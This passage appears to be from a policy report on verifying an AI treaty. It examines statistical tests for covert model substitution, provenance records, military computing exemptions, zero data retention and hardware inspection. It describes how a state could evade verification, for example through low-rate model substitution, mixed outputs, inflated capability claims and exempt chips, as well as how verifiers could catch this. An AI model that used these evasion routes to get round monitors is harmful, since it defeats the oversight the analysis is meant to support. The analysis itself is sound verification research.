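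### Why occasional substitution is hard to see

A company could also use the substitute for only some requests. When the substitute handled about a quarter of the traffic, CertClaim caught between 71% and 100% of the services with one batch of tasks. Substitution at much lower rates is harder to detect. Song, who proposes cryptographic proofs of which model ran in *FlashProve-Next*, calls low-rate substitution undetectable from the visible text alone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider can mix two models' answers at random to make detection harder.

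Two models can often write the same kind of answer, and the model a service names sometimes writes an odd one. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore describes a test that counts odd answers instead of judging each one. The test runs the named model on every answer to calculate how unlikely the words are under that model. It then adjusts for settings that make all the answers more or less predictable, and counts the answers that still look very unusual. The auditor needs the named model's weights, but only text from the service.

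The test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of any of the 26 ordinary honest services. With 200 requests and answers of up to 400 tokens, it caught substitutes for the model Qwen3.8-27B at these rates:

| Substitute | 5% of answers | 10% of answers | 25% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
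| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same older model, so how a provider runs a model can matter as much as which model it is.

Suppose that 1% of honest answers and half of a covert model's answers look odd. If the covert model wrote 1% of all answers, the verifier would need about 4,500 answers to meet the standard used earlier for plutonium (a 5% false alarm rate and 95% detection). If it wrote 0.1%, the verifier would need about 450,000. A tenfold smaller share requires a hundred times as many answers because the verifier must distinguish a small excess of odd answers from random variation in their number. With recomputation, the same drop in share raises the number of checks only tenfold, from about 300 to 3,000, provided the verifier can recognize each false record individually.

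For a treaty, identity tests are most useful against a covert model that serves the public under a listed model's name. A state that keeps the model for its own staff would not let the verifier query it. The verifier might obtain a document and test whether any listed model was likely to have written it, but people edit documents, and one model can rewrite another's work. Even for OpenAI's ten results, humans prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. After that much editing, the wording may be weak evidence of where the idea came from.

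### Chess with and without engines

Chess organizers face a similar problem when they suspect a player of secretly using a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any human. They can compare the player's moves with the engine's. Suppose a player of a certain strength normally chooses the move the engine ranks first in half of all difficult positions. Over 200 such positions, the expected number of matches is 100, with a standard deviation of about seven. Such a player would reach 135 matches by chance less than once in a million times.

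Where chess engines are banned, comparing a player's moves with an engine's can expose cheating. This works because the organizers know the player's normal strength from earlier games, and because honest players have no engine to help them. In correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move, the international federation allows engines. Every serious player's moves now resemble an engine's, so a close match is no longer suspicious.

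The organizers of a correspondence tournament that allows engines could have trouble detecting a player who secretly uses a stronger one. Suppose honest players choose the same move as a well-known public engine 95% of the time, and the secret engine does so 93% of the time. Over 200 moves, the expected matches are 190 and 186, only 1.3 standard deviations apart. Over 2,000 moves, the difference would exceed four standard deviations, but the organizers could interpret it this way only if they knew that the honest rate was 95%. Honest players use different engines, computers and amounts of time, so their rates could easily vary by two percentage points.

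Under a treaty that permits AI use, the verifier is in the same position as the organizers of correspondence chess. A state's normal performance depends on its listed models, computing power and experts, all of which change. Under a ban on nearly all AI use, the verifier's position would be closer to that of organizers of ordinary chess, because it could compare results with what people achieve unaided.

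### Enigma and the reconnaissance flights

In the Second World War, the Allies hid their codebreaking by giving the enemy a false explanation for its results. British codebreakers could read many German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine, and some of these gave the movements of supply convoys in the Mediterranean. Before attacking a convoy, the Allies often sent a reconnaissance aircraft for the enemy to see, so that the crews and their commanders could conclude that the aircraft had found the convoy.

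Each flight gave one attack an innocent explanation, but the pattern of attacks could still have been suspicious. If ordinary patrols would find about ten convoys in 100, with a standard deviation of three, the enemy could attribute 15 losses to bad luck, but not 40 unless it believed that many more aircraft were searching. It could have tested that belief by comparing how often aircraft appeared over convoys with how often they appeared over empty sea, because genuine searches often find nothing.

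Permitted AI use provides this sort of cover automatically, because listed models already work on most of the problems a state would want a covert model for. But keeping a source secret limits how much it can be used. The Allies could not act on every decrypted message, since too many successes might have led Germany to change its codes. A state with a covert model would also have to withhold or delay some of its results, which would make the model less useful. Monitoring results can therefore reduce the benefit of cheating even if it never proves a violation.

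A state that suspects that a rival has a secret advantage can also protect itself without proof. The German navy investigated more than once and concluded that Enigma was secure, but it still gave its Atlantic submarines a machine with a fourth rotor in February 1942. British codebreakers could not read most of those submarines' messages for the next ten months.

### Registered capability results

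Declarations could restore part of the missing baseline. Each party would register what its models can do, including the permitted models that only their developers use. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them. They recommend that, before using a system internally, companies describe its capabilities, evaluations and safety measures in a document for selected staff and government agencies. A treaty could require companies to give the same information to the verifier.

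A single score per model would not be enough, because more attempts or expert help can produce much better results. The register should contain scores for several amounts of computing power, with and without skilled users. It should also include failure rates, which are expensive to measure when success is rare. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true chance of success could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the chance is below one in 1,000, evaluators would need about 3,000 failures in a row. At $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in the British network test, that would cost about $500,000 for one task.

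A state with a covert model would have reason to exaggerate what its listed models can do, because this would make its results look less surprising. The verifier could test the state's claims by running the listed model on trusted chips. Suppose a state says that a listed model made a discovery, and that the model succeeds in one attempt in ten. If that is true, 30 new attempts have a 96% chance of reproducing the discovery at least once. The model's weights must date from before the discovery, and the model must have no internet access, so that it cannot simply repeat the published answer.

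### Provenance records for major results

A provenance record documents how someone obtained a result. Mathematicians have already drafted most of what it would contain. An advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) after receiving more than 600 replies to a survey. The group asks AI companies to name the model behind each result and publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost. It also asks companies that release many results at once to explain how they chose the problems and report how many of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve.

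The group wants these records so that people can understand and evaluate the mathematics. For the same reason, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* criticizes announcements that leave out the information needed for scientific evaluation and, according to the London Mathematical Society's summary, recommends that researchers disclose their use of AI. But a treaty verifier could use the same facts. The number of failures would help it distinguish a lucky success from a strong model, and it could compare the cost with the declared chip-hours.

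OpenAI's October release met some of these requests. Constantin reports that the company disclosed the approximate number of problems and the average amount of computing used per result, and published ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The advisory group had asked for a summary for each result and would have preferred that AI companies not test advanced problems on private models.

A treaty would need records that the owner cannot rewrite later. If the work ran in a declared data center, the provenance record could identify the original requests, whose hashes the verifier already holds. The verifier could then recompute the model's output, but would also have to read the prompt, because a listed model can write up an idea that someone else supplied. If the prompt already contains the main idea, the verifier has to ask where it came from.

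A scientist asked where a result came from may truthfully answer that it was their own. Mathematicians usually give talks about important work and answer colleagues' questions, which would make a false claim of authorship riskier. But a person can learn to explain a proof they did not discover, so a good explanation is only weak evidence of where the proof came from. This custom also applies only to work that its owners want to publish. A state that uses a covert model to plan a military operation or break into a network has no reason to publish the result.

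## Whether states will open classified and customer computing

Military and intelligence agencies have some of the strongest reasons both to use a covert model and to keep foreign inspectors away from their computers. A treaty could exempt their computing, but then none of the checks described so far would apply to it, and the state would legally have the unmonitored chips that Lifland warns about.

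### The size of a 5% exemption

Suppose a treaty exempts 5% of each country's computing and the verifier accounts for the rest with an error of 1%. Using the earlier estimates for the summer of 2026, the amounts in H100-equivalents are:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 29 million | 4 million |
| Exempt computing | 1.45 million | 200,000 |
| 1% error on the rest | 276,000 | 38,000 |

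In both countries the exemption is more than five times as large as the error. Halving the error would reduce the total the verifier can't see by only 8%, while halving the exemption would reduce it by 42%. The exemption is also safer for a cheating state. A random sample of records might still expose a covert model hidden within the accounting error, but nobody would ask for records from exempt chips.

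China's exempt computing could run four deployments of a million copies each, based on the earlier estimate of 46,000 H100-equivalents per deployment. At 40% utilization, it could also perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in a month, 400 times the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The American exempt computing could support a research program as large as OpenAI's was at the end of 2025.

If both countries exempted the same percentage of their computing, the American exemption would be much larger, equal to about 36% of China's entire fleet. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing at nine to one, which would raise that figure to 45%. An exemption set as a percentage also grows with the fleet. If China's computing grew 2.6-fold in a year, its exemption would grow from 200,000 to 520,000 H100-equivalents without any change to the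 treaty.

The wording of the exemption could matter even more than the percentage. If the treaty exempted a type of work, such as intelligence analysis, an operator could attribute any gap in its accounts to that work. The operator of the 10,000-chip cluster discussed earlier could account for the unexplained 24% of its time this way, and no inspector could check the claim. If the treaty instead exempted a fixed list of chips, operators at least couldn't use the exemption to explain gaps in the accounts for other chips.

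### Why government inference is the hardest part

When a company serves the public, outsiders can test its answers, and many of its staff could find another job if they reported a violation. A classified program has no outside customers to test its answers, and the government that might be cheating chooses the staff for their loyalty and can prosecute them for talking. The prompts may also be secret, since a question about a particular harbor suggests an interest in that harbor.

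Checking that AI chips are where a state declared them is one of the simplest inspections, but it requires the state to disclose their locations. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that a military that depends on its AI chips will not want a rival to know where they all are.

Classified work may also share a building with other work since, as Daley notes, the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. He draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison between missiles in silos and biological weapons. A silo is large, stays in one place and is easy to tell apart from other structures. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places AI computing between the two, because a large cluster is easy to see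 but its uses are mixed. Training is closer to the silo, while inference is closer to the fermenter because the same rack can answer a customer's question one minute and an intelligence officer's the next.

Governments can be secretive about AI even at home. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to publish it.

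### Access that exposes weaknesses

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have a general explanation for why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if:

least access the verifier needs ≤ most access the inspected state can tolerate

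For some weapons, no level of access meets this condition, even if both states would prefer a treaty to an arms race. The problem is worst where spying and satellites reveal too little and inspectors must enter sites that mix forbidden and permitted work. Inspections are less risky when a rival's intelligence services already know whatever the inspectors might see by accident.

A state that refuses to admit inspectors may be hiding a violation or protecting other secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* cites the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services protected him. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American investigators found no active program to build banned weapons. Under an AI treaty, a state that kept inspectors out of a military data center might be hiding a covert model,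 or it might only be hiding that its military has less computing power than its rivals believe.

Daley argues that better technology may not solve this problem, even though better analysis lets a verifier learn more from less data. The software that finds a forbidden training run in a set of records can also be used to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's chips are and how fast the country could mobilize them in a crisis. Even a narrow report may reveal a development schedule when combined with satellite images and data on hiring and supply chains. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival could extract from stored records using AI developed several years later.

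Better analysis of logs can make an agreement impossible if it also makes a state less willing to share them. Suppose a verifier needs monthly logs from 100 clusters and the other state is willing to provide them from 120. Better analysis then reduces the verifier's need to 60 clusters, but each log now reveals more, so the other state will provide logs from only 50. If it were still willing to provide them from 80, an agreement would be easier than before.

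Daley also describes how fear of spying can reinforce itself. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. His remedy is "filterability", which means designing monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state confirm what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced the leakage of other information in six limited verification tasks. Daley considers it conjecture that anyone could do so for a whole treaty against a hostile state.

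### Customers who leave no record

Companies have a similar conflict with their customers. Under zero data retention, an AI company promises not to keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would offer this to eligible customers of its most advanced models (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System*). The offer is meant for organizations that handle sensitive material such as health and financial records. OpenAI also previewed a system intended to spot patterns of misuse without exposing what customers wrote.

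Recomputation requires the original input and output. If the company has deleted them, the verifier may still hold their hash, but nobody can turn a hash back into text. Under Dean and Larsen's plan for slowing research, serving customers would take up 51% of a company's computing. If a fifth of that came from customers whose data the company does not retain, about 10% of its computing could not be recomputed, twice the 5% exemption.

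For this computing, Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme keeps the usual log entry but omits the transcript. It does the same for safety programs that read unretained prompts. An auditor can use the log to count the hours as customer service without reading any prompts. That suits Dean and Larsen's purpose of separating research from other uses. It is much less useful for detecting a covert model, because the operator supplies the model's name and the auditor has no transcript that could contradict it.

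A treaty could require companies to wait briefly before deleting customers' text. For example, the verifier would draw a random sample every hour, and the company would then delete everything else. At a rate of one request in 1,000, a hospital that sent 10,000 requests a day would have about ten of them recomputed by machines in an isolated facility. Once cryptographic proofs can cover ordinary answers, the company could instead produce a proof before deleting the text. Either way, some customers would have to accept a weaker promise than they have now, or wait longer for deletion.

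Promises of zero retention are hard to verify. In November 2026, OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many AI providers, withdrew its zero-retention badge from 125 endpoints (connections to particular providers' models) and shut off three providers. Radar Digital's *OpenRouter removes ZDR badge from 125 endpoints after leaks* (2026) attributes this to research that used about two million prompts and found that some providers had forwarded requests to third parties. Forwarding also matters to a treaty, because the company that logs a request may not be the one whose chips process it.

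*Vercel adds audited ZDR label for AI model providers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the cloud company Vercel will give a provider its new zero-data-retention (ZDR) label only after a security firm has examined the provider's code and infrastructure, tested how it handles live traffic and published the findings. Baseten, Modal and Wafer have started their audits. These audits are useful practice at letting outsiders inspect a working AI service, but a provider passes only if it has kept no text, which leaves a treaty verifier nothing to recompute.

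American law may also protect the content of customers' requests more strongly than totals of their computing use. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, finds that the government could probably require cloud companies to disclose routine data about computing, though requiring subjective or burdensome reports might violate the right to free speech. Under the third-party doctrine, people can lose some privacy protection for information they give to a company. The article argues that this may apply to figures on a customer's computing use but not to encrypted content. Accounting for chip-hours would then be easier to defend legally in the United States than recomputing customers' requests.

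### Analysis in a jointly secured cluster

Several proposals try to give the verifier an answer without giving it the data. In one, both sides build and guard a small data center that neither controls alone. Like the isolated facility for recomputation, it would take in records and release only a result, but it could also run other tests. *Verification for International AI Governance* would put this facility on neutral ground. Cankaya would keep it at the monitored site, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form.

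The results can still reveal secrets if the verifier chooses its questions freely. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among a million. A verifier that could ask whether a prompt mentions a certain submarine would soon learn about more than compliance. The parties could agree on the question in advance, such as whether a listed model produced the recorded answer, and select the records at random. But when testing what a model can do, the verifier needs to keep some questions secret, or the other side could train its model to fail them. The inspected state would then want assurance that the secret questions test only capability.

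### Confidential computing on the chip

Some leading AI chips already include confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside a protected part of the hardware and can produce a signed statement of what code is running there. A verifier could compare that statement with the register of approved models and code without seeing any prompts. The verifier would still learn which model ran and perhaps when, which a military would consider secret, though less sensitive than the prompts. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually give smaller margins of error than any other method.

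The main difficulty is trusting the chip. Nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese and American agencies would each have to believe that the other country's chips had no hidden functions. Cankaya doubts that states will trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone their own. Existing chips that prove insecure might also need replacing.

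NCC Group (2025) audited a commercial system of this general kind, Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud service designed to keep users' data private even from Google. It found several flaws, including one that might reveal a user's identity under particular conditions, though it rated that flaw hard to exploit. Audits are meant to find flaws before attackers do, but a rival intelligence service would look longer and would not publish what it found.

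### Inspecting the equipment

Inspectors can examine machines without reading anything the machines process. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) distinguishes several levels of inspection. A visual check with simple instruments causes little disruption, and inspectors could cover most of a data center this way. Opening a server interrupts its work but can reveal undeclared parts, such as an extra hard drive. X-rays can show whether a component differs from its official design. In a destructive teardown, inspectors take hardware away and can examine it for as long as they like.

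Inspectors need to open only a random sample of servers. If 5% of the servers contained forbidden parts and inspectors always recognized them, opening 59 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. MIRI estimates that the materials for a full set of physical defenses would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. For a cluster of 10,000 chips, at the earlier price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, that is less than about $3 million, not including pay for guards and inspectors.

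Inspectors also learn more about the host at each level. A visit reveals a site's location, layout and suppliers, and a server taken away for a teardown might still hold classified data unless its owner removes the storage first. But the storage is one of the parts inspectors most want to examine. Inspection alone also can't identify a covert model, which runs on ordinary, declared equipment.

### Separate facilities with a cap

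A treaty could instead allow classified work in a limited number of special facilities. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests research on data centers in shipping containers. Inspectors would examine the equipment and install monitors before the military moved the container to a secret location. The monitors would have to report without revealing their location. The verifier would learn how many chips the military had set aside, but not what queries people ran on them.

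A cap without any check on the models would prevent only large violations. If an attempt to break into a network takes 74 chip-hours, as estimated earlier, 5,000 chips of that type would be enough for about 48,000 attempts a month.

The cap would be more effective if combined with a check on what enters the container. Before sealing it, inspectors could confirm that the model's weights matched a registered hash, and a slow connection would then make it hard to bring in another model. Finding a covert model requires knowing which model is running, not what people use it for, so classified prompts could stay classified. The check would still not detect Cankaya's hardest case, an approved model put to a forbidden use.

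Militaries will want to adapt models using secret data, which complicates this compromise. Every adapted version would need its own hash, and someone would have to test whether the adaptation had pushed the model over the treaty's limit. The jointly secured cluster could run that test without revealing the weights, if both sides trusted it.

### How ready the tools are

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisory board, says it is already possible, or soon will be, to verify how much computing a party has and how the party divides it between training and inference. The finer checks that classified work requires are further off. *Verification for International AI Governance* is optimistic about the next few years, but says rules on data-center computing could not be verified if they took effect today. For AI-enabled weapons, it expects only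 limited verification even after five years of serious effort. Monitoring devices outside the chip might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new features inside chips would take years.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Until then, a verifier would depend more on staff testimony, which is weakest against a small, carefully chosen team.

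The closest thing to a pilot in 2026 is a commercial audit such as Vercel's. *A red line and oversight framework for government AI* proposes that AI companies and their government customers agree on a neutral auditor to check compliance with rules on the use of force. Such an agreement between a supplier and its own government would be much easier to reach than one between rival states, and its rule on force would still leave logistics and research unrestricted.

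### For and against a military exemption

Opponents of an exemption can argue that a verifier that accounted perfectly for 95% of China's computing would still miss the remaining 200,000 H100-equivalents. These would belong to the institutions most likely to want a covert model. *Verification for International AI Governance* addresses this concern by assuming from the start that treaties may have to govern even very sensitive uses, and it looks only for methods compatible with secrecy.

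Critics argue that no major power would sign such a treaty, and some reject AI arms control altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that the United States and China are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the chips, factories, talent and energy behind it. This is a strong objection to counting AI systems but a weaker one to counting chips, which are physical objects. Still, because AI is general-purpose, a cap on chips would limit a country's industry as well as its weapons, which would make it hard to negotiate.

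Removing the exemption would also make the verifier's job harder. Cankaya thinks checks that can withstand a determined cheater are especially necessary if a treaty covers military AI, because states would have more to gain from evading them. Since today's verification tools are immature, a treaty without exemptions might rest on military declarations that nobody could confirm.

Past treaties offer precedents for both positions. States waited decades to agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention, until they had solved verification. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. A government's view of exemptions will probably depend on which of these weapons it thinks a covert model resembles. A small exemption is tolerable if a hidden model offers only a modest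 advantage, but neither side can safely grant the other an exemption if such a model could decide a war.

A compromise would exempt a fixed number of chips in sealed facilities and require a check of each model brought in. The number would be contentious because countries have different amounts of computing. A limit of 200,000 H100-equivalents for each country would cover 5% of China's computing but only 0.7% of America's, so the United States would have far fewer exempt chips than if both countries could exempt 5%. The parties could also start with a high limit and lower it as verification tools improved. While the limit was high, though, a state could train a forbidden model on its exempt chips and keep a copy.
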